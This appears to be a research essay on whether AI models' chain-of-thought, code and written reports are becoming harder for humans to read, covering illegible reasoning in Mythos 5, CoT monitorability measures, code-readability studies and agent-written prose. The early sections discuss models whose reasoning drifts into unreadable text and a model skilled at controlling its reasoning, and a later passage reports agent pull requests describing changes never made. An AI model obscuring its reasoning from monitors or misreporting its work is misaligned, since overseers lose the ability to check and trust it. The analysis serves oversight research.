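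The worst examples came from a few reinforcement learning tasks with very long attempts. On a card puzzle late in training, the model began in understandable language and gradually moved to strings of card symbols, arrows, hyphens, skull emojis and invented terms. It did this in most attempts that involved long reasoning. It typically returned to a more normal style shortly before calling a tool or replying to a person.

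The change also appeared outside training. Anthropic had other models test Mythos 5 in about 2,900 sessions, and a model judge rated the transcripts. Illegible reasoning was clearly more common in Mythos 5 than in Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.6. In one session, a Chinese word appeared in the middle of an English sentence.

Later documents do not show a simple trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 appeared three weeks after the one for Mythos 5. A passage quoted in *claude sonnet 5 is not frontier but has its uses* says illegible reasoning had increased somewhat from earlier models, though mostly in the form of dense or repetitive text. The summaries of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, do not mention dense reasoning, but this omission is poor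 evidence of improvement. The September summary also reports that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what its reasoning contains, which the company took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Anthropic reports that testers found Fable 5.2, released in November, clearer in its communication than past Fable and Mythos models. This finding concerns what the model tells users, which could become clearer without any change in its reasoning. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the new model's system card, lists awareness of graders and control over reasoning among the subjects the card still covers.

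Google DeepMind researchers Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that changes in training or model design could make models' reasoning unreadable to people. They propose measuring legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer). A language model assigns both scores, which makes the method inexpensive, but it could fail to flag reasoning that only models can follow.

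Tech Times UK reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Samples of reasoning from o3, an older OpenAI model, contain repeated fragments such as "disclaim disclaim illusions". One commentator blames much of the repetition on safety training that acted directly on the reasoning, but adds that words had begun to take on new meanings before that training.

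Strange reasoning does not by itself show that a model will write strange code, because developers train the two differently. Tests and judges score the code and messages, while the reasoning can normally take any form that helps the model reach a good result. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 refers to a practice of not training on the model's chain of thought, but the company has accidentally departed from that practice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function and affected Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

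Mythos 5's return to a normal style before tool calls also matters, because an agent writes its code to files through tool calls. The most extreme reasoning came from a card game, where there was no code to maintain. Text that people cannot read is not necessarily easy for other models to read.

Still, habits from a model's private reasoning may spread to its work. People who tried Mythos 5 before its release told Anthropic that its writing was dense and hard to follow in places, and that it volunteered fewer explanations of what it was doing. Anthropic noted that users had made similar complaints about earlier models. The model's private style may have carried over into its messages, but judges that had read the whole session, or too little practice in writing for people, could also explain the complaints.

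## How model-written code compares with human-written code

If training were already making agents' code harder for people to read, the code should show it. Researchers have compared model-written and human-written code on many thousands of tasks, nearly always using automatic scores for readability, style or complexity. The two often score about the same, and which scores better can depend on how a score treats length and comments. None of these studies gave people and a fixed model the same code to read, so they can find faults in model-written code but cannot show that it suits machine readers better than human ones.

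### Similar readability, different faults

*Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compares human code with code from GPT-5, Claude 4.6, DeepSeek-v4, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 on 2,735 Python tasks. The tasks are 1,000 functions from open-source projects and 1,735 problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website. All the human code dates from before 2022, so a language model is very unlikely to have helped write it.

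To score this much code, the researchers trained a statistical model on 360 snippets that people had labelled as readable or unreadable. The model uses features such as line length, blank lines, and the wording of names and comments. On snippets held back from training, it matched the human labels 74.4% of the time.

The models' code scored higher than the human code in 57.5% of comparisons on open-source functions and 51.2% on LeetCode problems. Gemini 3 did best on the open-source functions (64.7%), and GPT-5 did worst on LeetCode (41.8%), where the comparison was with the most upvoted human solution to each problem. The overall difference was statistically significant but very small. The scorer is wrong about a quarter of the time, so these results support, at most, the conclusion that the two are about equal. The 360 snippets also predate language models, so the scorer might miss new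 kinds of unreadability in model-written code.

In 2025, the software company Atlassian compared code from its own agent with code from its developers and found the two comparably readable, according to *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?* (Horikawa, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026). Atlassian has an interest in a favourable result, but its finding agrees with the independent comparison by Ye and colleagues.

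Human and model-written code can have similar totals but different faults. Two of the researchers read 1,000 pairs of human and model-written code and recorded the faults in the less readable member of each pair. The human code was less readable in 733 pairs and the model's code in 267.

| Fault | Human code | Model code |
|---|---|---|
| Missing comments | 60 | 10 |
| Inconsistent style | 58 | 15 |
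| Excessive complexity | 41 | 48 |
| Poor structure | 24 | 16 |
| Poor names | 22 | 21 |
| Unexplained constants | 7 | 8 |
| Duplicated code | 6 | 2 |
| Redundant comments | 3 | 24 |

The counts are too low for every snippet to have received a label, so the order within each column is more reliable than comparisons between columns. The model code was also the most readable of five models' attempts at each task, so typical model code probably has more faults.

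People tended to explain their code too little, while models wrote needlessly complicated logic and comments that repeated the code. The models weren't prompted to do either, so both are probably learned habits. These two faults also hinder agents, so without a test of how well agents read the code, the simplest interpretation is that they make it worse for everyone.

The researchers also noticed that the models sometimes called unfamiliar libraries without explaining what the calls did. This fault more plausibly favours machine readers, because a model that saw a library's documentation in training may recognise the call at once, while a maintainer has to look it up. The paper does not report how often the models left such calls unexplained.

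### How much the prompt matters

Ye and colleagues also tested whether better prompts make code more readable. They gave 328 short programming problems to Claude 4.6, using 16 different prompts for each. Every prompt had a bare description of the task and up to seven other elements, such as examples, a role for the model to play, or instructions about style. They analyzed the 5,024 solutions that passed the problems' tests.

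Adding a description of the desired style to a bare prompt significantly improved readability, and so did adding a list of things to avoid. Removing either from a prompt with all seven elements made no significant difference, perhaps because the other elements gave the same information. Only removing the function signature, which gives the function's name and inputs, made a significant difference. Together, the seven elements explained less than 30% of the variation in readability scores.

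Some of the difference between human and model code is therefore a default that users can change. However, the experiment used short, self-contained functions, and the same scorer judged the results. It does not show whether a line about style in a context file would still affect an agent's code after hours of work on a large project.

### What the maintainability index measures

Many other comparisons rely on the maintainability index, which Oman and Hagemeister introduced in the early 1990s. A common version runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores meant to indicate code that is easier to maintain:

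```
MI = max(0, (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L) × 100/171)
```

*L* is the number of lines of code. *G* is the cyclomatic complexity, which for a single function is usually one plus the number of points where the code chooses between paths. *V* is the Halstead volume, which is the total number of operators (such as `+` and `return`) and operands (such as names and numbers) in the code, multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct ones.

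Length matters far more than branching in this formula. Doubling the number of lines lowers the score by 6.6 points if nothing else changes, about as much as adding 49 branches, which lower it by 0.13 each.

Radon, a widely used tool for Python, also rewards comments. It adds a term inside the brackets:

```
+ 50 sin(√(2.4 C))
```

*C* is the number of comment lines as a percentage of code lines, treated as an angle in degrees and converted to radians. Comments can raise the score by as much as 29 points, regardless of their content.

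The three versions of the late-fee function show how badly this can go wrong. They have the same volume and branching, because replacing each name with a different one changes neither. The readable version has nine lines of code and one comment, the compressed version has one line and no comments, and the version with leftover remarks from the session has nine lines and three comments. The table compares their scores.

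| Version | Basic index | Index with comments |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | baseline | baseline |
| One line, meaningless names | +20.8 | +2.4 |
| Readable names, obscure comments | 0 | +8.6 |

When the index includes the comment term, the readable version scores lowest and the version with the comment "option B, as agreed" scores highest. Some tools count statements instead of lines, which removes the one-line version's advantage, but the version with obscure comments still scores highest. The index does not measure whether names are meaningful, so an agent could switch to names like `a` and `b` everywhere without lowering the code's score.

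Comments affect the index in real data too. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) measured 65,663 Python programs that 73 models had written for programming-contest problems. Among correct solutions to easy problems, those by OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were similar in length (12.3 and 12.8 lines) and complexity (5.9 and 6.1). But o3 scored 82.1 on the index and DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.9, most likely because o3 wrote an average of 3.6 comment lines per program, while DeepSeek-R1 wrote almost none. The study had no human code for comparison.

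### Why style and maintainability can disagree

Pylint is a program that checks Python code against a long list of rules, including rules about naming, line length and missing documentation. Its default score is:

```
score = 10 − 10 × (5E + W + R + C) / S
```

*E*, *W*, *R* and *C* are the numbers of errors, warnings, suggestions for restructuring and breaches of convention, and *S* is the number of statements. Because the formula divides by *S*, long code can score as well as short code. The maintainability index penalises length and ignores most of Pylint's rules. Breaking an overlong line in two can therefore raise the Pylint score and lower the index without changing how complicated the program is.

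*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the two scores disagreed when agents maintained real projects. The benchmark has 100 tasks from 68 Python repositories. In each task, agents start from an old version of a project and try to pass the tests of a version that is, on average, 233 days newer. One agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, then a second agent changes the code. They repeat this up to 20 times.

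The researchers then compared the agents' code with the human developers' code on the tasks the agents had solved. Of the 20 models, 15 scored better than the developers on Pylint more often than they scored worse, but all 20 did worse on the maintainability index. The models also changed fewer lines. The researchers conclude that models learn visible conventions more easily than good overall design, and that the developers used their extra lines to improve the code's structure.

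That conclusion is plausible. A developer who moves code out of a large file changes many lines and leaves shorter files behind, while an agent that adds a condition to an existing function changes few lines and leaves the function longer. But the instructions could have produced the same result, because they limited the programming agent to changes that the requirements called for. The developers had no such limit, and their seven months of work probably included some tidying that no test required.

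The results also show only how often each side won, so the typical difference in the index could be small. Most models solved fewer than half the tasks, which leaves fewer than 50 comparisons for each.

If the agents' code really is more tangled, it seems worse for every reader, since poor structure hinders models too. The instruction to make minimal changes was deliberate, but its purpose was to keep the work focused, and a small change is usually easier for a human reviewer to check.

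### Short functions give the opposite result

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C with versions by three models. The models received only each function's signature and written description. Their code scored better on the maintainability index in every language, averaging 68.5 against 60.6 for the human code in Python, 66.7 against 59.8 in Java, and 62.2 against 52.1 in C.

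The researchers warn against taking this as a sign of quality, because the models' functions were only about half as long as the human-written ones. For Python, the formula attributes 6.3 points of the 7.9-point gap to length, based on the average lengths, and only about 0.2 to the difference in branching. They suspect the models' functions were shorter because they did less, leaving out error handling, unusual cases and checks on the input.

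These models were also old or fairly small, including GPT-3.5 for Python and Java. *code_transformed* (2025) likewise found that models' solutions generally scored higher on maintainability than human ones. However, *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of this research, cites a study in which models wrote code that was "shorter yet more complicated" than the reference solutions.

Differences between the tasks may help explain the conflict with Chen, Xu and colleagues' result. A model that writes one function from a brief description can score well by writing very little. An agent that edits an existing project starts with its long files, and a small edit doesn't shorten them. Neither result is good evidence of how quickly a maintainer would understand the code.

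Improta and colleagues' analysis of style is more relevant to drift. They trained simple statistical models to predict the next token in each author's code, then tested how well each model predicted the other authors' code. Code from the three language models grouped together, apart from the human code, and used 12% to 15% fewer distinct tokens. The language models seem to share a recognisable style, but a repetitive style could be easier to read for people as well as for models.

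### Code that developers kept

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, studied model-written code that had become part of a project, after developers could edit or reject it. They searched GitHub for comments in which programmers credited a model, such as "generated by ChatGPT". They matched 36,855 functions and other pieces of code, and 7,471 whole files, to human code of similar length from the same project and in the same language. The human code predated the project's first comment crediting a model.

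The researchers compared 77 measures and found that most differences were tiny. In Python classes, for example, the significant differences in design were only 0.06 to 0.13 standard deviations. Checks of small samples suggested that about 87% of the functions and 98% of the files labelled as model-written came from a model. Mislabelled code may therefore have hidden some differences, but probably not large ones.

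The model-written files had a higher proportion of comments, but the comparison is unfair because the search could only find code with at least one comment about its origin. Because of the matching, the comparison also could not show that models write longer code.

The difference in duplication was clearer. About 14.3% of lines in the model-written files were duplicates, compared with 27.6% in the human files, mostly because the human files shared more code with other files. By contrast, figures from the company GitClear show a rising share of copied code across the industry and a falling share of code that developers move or reorganise. *Beyond Passing Tests* treats these figures as weaker evidence.

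Mao and colleagues also tracked the code after it was added. Code written with AI and human code differed little in the first week, but over 30 and 90 days, the code written with AI received more edits from more people and took longer to stabilize. A different developer first changed it after 28 days on average, compared with 11 days for human code.

These delays might mean colleagues found the code hard to take over. But the developers may also have used AI for parts of the project that were unfinished or that only they worked on. Most of the code came from general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, so the study is also weak evidence about agents that edit whole projects themselves.

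### When agents try to improve readability

Horikawa and colleagues studied changes that agents described as improving readability. They searched 1.38 million commits (saved sets of changes) by five coding agents for words such as "readability" and "clarity". Only 4,115 commits, or 0.3%, contained such a word. Other commits may have made code clearer without mentioning it.

The researchers could measure 403 of these commits, all involving Python code, before and after the change. The maintainability index fell in 56.1% of them and cyclomatic complexity rose in 42.7%. Complexity fell in only 9.7%, although simplifying long or complicated logic was the most common aim in a sample the researchers read. The agents pursued this aim more often than human developers had in an earlier study (42.4% of commits against 18.2%) and worked on names less often (14.3% against 20.3%).

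These figures overstate the problem. The median change in the index was only −0.12 points on a 100-point scale. Code grew longer in 71.5% of the commits, which lowers the index almost automatically. Splitting a long function into several short ones can also raise a file's total complexity, because each new function adds at least one path. In one example from the study, an agent replaced tangled text formatting and error handling with one standard function, which clearly helps a human reader.

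The study did not measure comparable human commits, so human attempts might have moved the scores in the same direction. It also did not test the code on readers, human or machine. Agents' attempts to improve readability often failed to improve the standard scores, but the late-fee example shows that those scores may have little to do with readability.

### What happens as agents build on their own code

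*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured two specific faults instead of using the maintainability index. It tested 15 models on 36 programming projects, divided into 196 stages. At each stage, an agent with no memory of the earlier sessions had to extend the code from the previous stage to meet new requirements.

The first measure, erosion, is the share of a project's complexity that sits in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. Each function counts in proportion to its complexity times the square root of its length. The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or that match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

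Erosion rose in 77% of the projects and verbosity in 75.5%. In one project, the main function in Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 lines to 240 as the agent kept adding nearly identical branches for new options. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for code in 473 human-run Python repositories. The human projects were different programs, though, and many were mature libraries, so some of the gap may come from the kind of software.

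The increasingly messy code may have hurt the agents too. They got the core functions right in 64.6% of first stages but only 35.5% of last stages, while the average cost of a stage more than doubled. Later stages may simply be harder, but the pattern is more consistent with code getting worse for all readers, human and AI, than with code becoming better suited to machines.

Prompting GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of wasteful habits also reduced its erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But the share of stages in which it passed every test fell too, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Even with such prompts, most models' code started out better but still got worse from stage to stage.

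### Successive models on the same tasks

The most useful comparison for detecting drift would follow successive models on the same tasks, but few studies do this. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) notes that research on model-written code has concentrated on short-term measurements. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) follows several versions but measures only whether their code passes tests.

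*SlopCodeBench* allows a rough comparison, although it was not designed for one. The table shows the average scores of successive models from two companies. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
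| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 |

Code from Anthropic's models became slightly messier, while code from OpenAI's became much tidier. The scores varied widely from stage to stage, with standard deviations of about 0.2 for erosion, so the small rise for Opus may be noise. The fall for GPT is harder to dismiss and is evidence against the idea that more capable models inevitably write messier code. It suggests that differences in training or in the companies' agent software matter more than capability. But neither score measures names, the content of comments or how long a person takes to understand the code, so both could improve while the code became harder for people to read.

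*SWE-CI* also covers successive models, and newer models from the same company always did better at passing tests over many rounds of changes. Each model had to work with code it had written itself, so a newer model might do better because it writes code that is easier to extend, or because it copes better with bad code. The second explanation would be a concern for human maintainers, who would have to work with the same bad code without the newer model's abilities. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having programmers and one fixed model work on every model's code.

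## Comments, change descriptions and reports written by agents

The maintainability index can rise when a comment is added, but it doesn't measure whether the comment is clear. Many people who work with coding agents complain that the agents' comments, pull request descriptions and end-of-task reports are unclear. These complaints are more specific than most complaints about agents' code, and they describe several different faults.

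### The style users call Claudish

Programmers have nicknamed one style of agent prose "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude models. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, computer scientist Yuntian Deng says it uses compact technical vocabulary to describe fairly complicated relationships in very short statements. Examples include "gated on", which roughly means that one thing must wait for another to happen first, and "load-bearing", for a part that other parts rely on. The words come from existing technical fields, but Claude uses them unusually often and combines them in unusual ways. Deng built a translator that turns Claudish into plainer English, and it has had over a million views on X.

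People can learn the style. Deng says that regular users come to understand it immediately, and he has caught himself calling things "byte-identical". A report may therefore be clear to a developer who runs the agent every day but baffling to an outside auditor, so any measurement of human legibility depends on who takes part.

Long tasks may make the style stronger. *What it feels like to work with Mythos* (2026), by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who had early access to Claude Fable 5, describes the model working for several hours on an interactive map of travel times. The model started many other agents to research flights and trains, and more to test the code it wrote, and it kept notes on its progress. Mollick remarked separately in June that Fable develops its own dialect on long tasks, as its many agents reinforce one another's wording. The report from one nine-hour task made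 sense to him but took far too much effort to read, and he advised asking for plain English. This is one user's impression, and he did not systematically compare long tasks with short ones.

### Counting difficult constructions

Clark and colleagues measured the style by counting constructions that earlier experiments had linked to slower or less accurate reading. The examples in the table come from text the models wrote.

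| Feature | Example | Why it may slow a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word sequences | "verified red against the original" | People take longer over words they did not expect |
| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader has to work out which nouns belong together |
| A noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader has to revise the word's grammatical role |
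| A lifeless subject with a verb meant for living things | "the whole conversation is eating its own tail" | Readers use the difference between living and lifeless things to work out a sentence |
| A relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | The object comes before its verb, and no word marks the start of the clause |
| Related words far apart | "a cat who can always get up and away is" | The reader has to remember "cat" until "is" |

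The researchers had nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot AI each look for bugs in five small Python projects and fix them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the project's owner and asked about particular fixes, usually over 11 turns. The researchers also collected ten chats from each of 12 models and 70 school essays from each of 14 models.

For coding, the researchers analysed only the reply at the end of each turn, leaving out the code changes, the messages between tool calls, and a notes file that each agent wrote at the end. The coding results therefore concern reports to a user, not comments or pull request descriptions.

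Clark and colleagues used two baselines. The first was human writing, which consisted of film and television subtitles for chat, Stack Exchange text for coding, and 2,934 high-scoring essays by American school students. The second was a paraphrase of the models' own text, made by software that translated each sentence into Japanese and back. This roughly preserves the content but changes the wording. If a construction is rarer in the paraphrase, the model probably used it in place of a more ordinary wording with the same meaning.

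After round-trip translation, text from nearly all the larger models contained fewer rare word pairs. In most cases, it also contained fewer nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects with verbs meant for living things, and relative clauses without "that". Stacked nouns and long distances between related words generally became less common in chat and coding, but not in the essays. However, translation software tends to replace unusual wording with common wording in any text, so good human prose would probably change in the same direction. The small Llama models and the base version of Olmo, another small open model, provide a partial check, because the number of rare word pairs in their text changed little or not at all.

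The comparison with human writing is less complete because the paper gives no human figures in chat or coding for rare word sequences, nouns used as verbs or lifeless subjects. All nine larger models used more rare word sequences and lifeless subjects than people did, but this finding comes from the essays, and the people who wrote those were in grades 6 to 12. In chat, most of the nine models' writing also had more stacked nouns, more relative clauses without "that", and longer distances between related words than the film subtitles used for comparison. But a conversation about whether to rent or buy a home can easily exceed film dialogue on these measures.

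Nobody tested how well people understood the models' text. Clark and colleagues infer from earlier experiments on each construction that the text is difficult. That inference is reasonable for general readers but weaker for programmers, who may read a phrase like "dry-run write prevention" without slowing down.

The effects differed considerably between models. Within the Olmo family, they were smallest in the base model, larger in the version trained to follow instructions, and largest in the version trained to reason. This suggests that the style comes from later training rather than from pretraining text, although the evidence comes from only one family of small models.

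The researchers also tested whether a length penalty could cause part of the style. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to describe an event in one sentence, where it could choose between equally correct forms such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote". A setting called β controlled how strongly training held the model to its original habits. In theory, the best result of this training satisfies:

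```
odds of short form after = odds before × e^(λΔ/β)
```

Here λ is the penalty per token and Δ is the number of tokens the short form saves. With β at 0.04 and one token saved, a penalty of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 1.3, and a penalty of 0.1 by about 12. With β at zero, the formula sets no limit on the odds, and every model trained with a penalty ended up almost always using the short form.

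The habit carried over to new kinds of sentences with an optional "that". Of four unrelated constructions, only one shifted (from "the roof of the old house" towards "the old house's roof"), and only when β was zero. So a length penalty can teach a model to skip small words, but the experiment does not show that it also produces invented terms or long strings of nouns.

### Other companies' models and newer releases

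Despite the style's name, Clark and colleagues found many of its features in GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 as well as Claude. In *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, the blogger cmart (August 2026) judged that Kimi K3 sounded like Claude because it had partly learned from Claude's output, while GPT-5 and Gemma 4 wrote more normally. That opinion mainly concerns short, punchy sentences in articles, so it does not contradict the findings on technical reports.

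The best evidence of a recent change concerns Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026. It scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of Clark and colleagues' 21 comparisons of difficult features, and in eight of those the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap.

Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026), a study by a search-marketing company, found a similar change in articles on 9,974 topics. The mix of words in Opus 5.5's articles differed from human articles 19% less than Opus 5's did. Between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, however, the difference from human word choice grew by 8%. Opus 5.5 also scored 37% lower than Opus 5 for "mannered prose", meaning metaphor and flourish in place of direct statements, though it was still at about 1.6 times the human level. Claude Opus 5 assigned those scores, so they reflect one model's judgment of style rather than people's. The study also covered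 articles, which are a different kind of writing from coding reports.

There is less evidence on the releases after that. Anthropic's testers found Fable 5.2 clearer than its predecessors, but Clark and colleagues had finished collecting their data before it came out. As late as 27 November, jonathanbreitg (2026) complained in *Claudes just want to have fun!* of having to interpret "dense, nonsensical, simile-full" prose from agents. The post is half-joking and does not tie the complaint to a particular version.

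### Four different faults

Complaints about agents' prose often mix up invented labels, missing context, compression and padding. Suppose an agent changes the late-fee function to give members seven days before a fee starts instead of three. A plain description would be "Members now get 7 days' grace instead of 3. Nothing changes for non-members." The table shows how each fault might affect it.

| Fault | Faulty description | What the reader needs |
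|---|---|---|
| Invented label | "Moves members to the long-fuse path." | A definition of the label |
| Missing context | "Uses option B, so the earlier objection no longer applies." | The earlier discussion |
| Compression | "Member-gated 3-to-7-day grace bump, non-member window unchanged." | Time to unpack the grammar |
| Padding | "As part of ongoing improvements to the borrowing experience, this change updates the grace period for members from 3 days to 7." | Fewer words |

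**Invented labels.** One user had to ask what an agent meant by a "3-submission backtest budget", even after following the session. A backtest tries out a method on past data, so the phrase could mean a limit on backtests for each submission or a total that three submissions share. Another user reports the sentence "The morning's slim-scan fix cured the scan hang", and thinks the model invents code names while reasoning and then uses them in its reports. Short labels are useful once everyone knows what they mean, but the problem is using them with readers who have never seen a definition. An agent starting a new session has the same problem, and searching the repository will not help if the label appears nowhere else.

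One programmer found an example of missing context in the docstring for a class that runs an eight-step analysis. An earlier version contained a warning that only the first step worked. Once the other steps were ready, the new version included the statement "All 8 steps run end-to-end".

Someone who remembers the warning will read this as good news, but a newcomer may wonder why anyone would expect some steps not to run, or whether the class has a mode that skips them. The sentence is relevant only to people who saw the old docstring, so it belongs in the pull request description. In the docstring, "Runs the analysis in eight steps" would be enough. The confusion is minor here because the rest of the docstring describes the first and last steps and names the output file.

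Worse, the same programmer has seen both Fable and GPT-5.5 correct a document by writing that a result is 10 and not 5 because the earlier calculation counted something twice, although later readers will never see the 5. Another user asked for a corrected version of a report and got findings marked "Retracted" and a table of changes at the start, even though the new readers had not seen the first version.

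A fresh agent also lacks this history. It can find the old text quickly if the project keeps past versions, but it has to realise it should look.

**Compression.** A compressed description contains the necessary facts but leaves out the small words that show how they fit together. Metaphor can have a similar effect. One user quotes Fable 5 as writing "The prompt will lag the disk", meaning that information in the prompt may be older than the file on the disk. A reader who knows how agents work can figure this out, but the literal version is easier to understand. Of the four faults, compression is the most likely to hinder people more than models, because dense sentences are only slightly harder for a model to read.

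**Padding.** In *Write for people* (Normcore Tech, August 2026), Vicki Boykis complains that she can no longer make sense of pull request titles and descriptions. She contrasts "Bumped dependencies", which tells a programmer that the project now uses newer versions of its packages, with a 27-word alternative that begins "Performed a scheduled dependency refresh as part of ongoing maintenance practices". The longer version includes one useful fact, that the updates were all minor, but a reviewer has to find it among phrases that add nothing.

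Padding helps no reader, though it may burden a busy reviewer more than an agent. It can also occur together with compression, so that a report has too many sentences and each one is hard to understand. This explains how users can complain that the same report is both too long and too dense.

### Change descriptions in real projects

Studies of pull requests are less negative than the complaints, but they mostly measure accuracy and structure. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) measured how closely descriptions match the code changes they accompany. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, agents averaged 0.825 and people 0.782 when similarity was measured with one language model, and agents averaged 0.936 and people 0.929 with another. Agents' descriptions appear to match the code at least as closely as people's do.

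However, a description that only restates the code would also get a high score. A reviewer can already see the code but often needs to know why the agent changed it. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) advises agent developers to go beyond combining individual commit messages, so that descriptions explain the intent and scope of the whole change.

Serious mismatches between a pull request's description and its code are uncommon. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found them in 1.7% of agents' pull requests, including some that described changes the agent had not made. These pull requests took 3.5 times longer to merge. A false description misleads a machine reviewer as much as a human one, and rewriting it in clearer English would not help.

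*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five agents. OpenAI's Codex used the most headings and lists, Claude Code wrote long descriptions with emojis, and Cursor mostly wrote polite plain text. Developers merged 82.6% of Codex's pull requests and 43.0% of GitHub Copilot's.

The researchers suggest that clear organisation may help reviewers, but warn that Codex's changes may also have been simpler. The timing also casts doubt on the first explanation, because half of Codex's pull requests closed within 0.02 hours (a little over a minute), which is hardly enough time to read a description and check the code. Many users had probably decided to accept the change before the pull request existed. These pull requests also predate Fable 5, so they aren't evidence about the dialect Mollick described.

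### Whether this prose suits machine readers

None of these studies gave people and a fresh model the same agent report in both Claudish and plain English, so there is no direct support for the claim that models understand Claudish better than plain English. In the closest study, *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) told models to compress texts without worrying about human readers. The compressed texts mixed languages, abbreviations, symbols and emojis. On ten long passages with three questions each, university students were less accurate with the compressed versions than with the originals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro remained highly accurate.

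The models still performed better with plain English. In a larger test with 214 questions, Gemini answered 97.2% correctly from the original texts and between 77.1% and 93.5% from the compressed versions, depending on which model had compressed them. The compressed versions did cost less to process. In one setting, the compressed text was 27.9% as long as the original, and performance was nearly as good.

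Machine legibility includes how much compute a model needs to read a text as well as how reliably it understands it, so a text like this could be more legible to a model overall even if the model makes a few more mistakes. But heavier compression often led the reading model to reason for longer, which offset some of the compute saved.

Zhu and colleagues also found that their compressed text was much harder for language models to predict than the original, with 14 to 22 times the perplexity. Models can evidently use text that they would have been very unlikely to predict, so the rare word sequences in Claudish do not show that models have trouble reading it.

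Claudish is far less extreme than this compressed text. It is still grammatical English, it appears without anyone requesting it, and it is often too long. The experiment shows that prose can become much harder for people to read while remaining usable for models, but it doesn't show that this has happened with Claudish.

A general habit of style could explain much of Claudish without any adaptation to machine readers. *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) traces how Claude's favourite phrases change with new releases. "You're absolutely right!" was notorious in 2025, but by the new year users were complaining about other phrases. One user counted "load-bearing" 0.5 times per 10,000 words in Opus 4.6 and 12 times in Opus 4.7. The exact increase is uncertain because only one person counted, but many others also complained about the word. Neither phrase seems to offer a machine reader any special benefit.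 Jadhav points out that a metaphor used for everything no longer distinguishes anything, which would make it equally uninformative to a model.

Dense prose also appears where the intended readers are clearly people. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that scientific texts revised or written by language models contain fewer common function words than human-written ones, which suggests that more of their words carry content. Coding reports may therefore be dense partly because models write densely in general.

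Agents may also fail to consider what their readers know. This would explain invented labels and missing context, but not the habit of turning nouns into verbs. If this is the cause, a fresh model that hasn't seen the agent's earlier work should be confused by the same references as a person, and agents should write more clearly when told who the reader is. Users do report better results when they ask for plain English or point the agent to a writing guide, although the improvement isn't reliable. If a fresh model understood an unexplained label as well as a definition, but people did not, that would be better evidence of a learned preference for machine readers than any count of unusual words.

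## Repositories, data formats and languages designed for agents

It is uncertain whether agents' writing has drifted towards machine readers on its own, but some developers openly design for those readers. Some organise whole projects around agents, and others invent compact notations that take less computation to process. These choices are easier to study than learned habits because the developers usually explain their reasons.

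### OpenAI's agent-written product

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI built a software product without writing any code by hand. The team started with an empty repository in late August 2025. Codex wrote the application, its tests, its documentation and the internal tools, including the first AGENTS.md file. After five months, the repository held about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. That averages more than 650 lines per pull request, which is a lot for a team of three engineers, later seven, to read. Hundreds of people at OpenAI used the product. The team estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long, but it had no comparison project.

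An engineer describes a task, and Codex makes the change and opens a pull request. Codex then reviews its own work, requests reviews from other agents, and revises until they all approve. People may review the change but don't have to, and agents often merge their own pull requests.

Lopopolo writes that the team optimised the repository first for legibility to Codex, and that the code need not match human taste as long as it is "correct, maintainable, and legible to future agent runs". "Maintainable" could include some concern for human readers, but agents maintain the code in this project.

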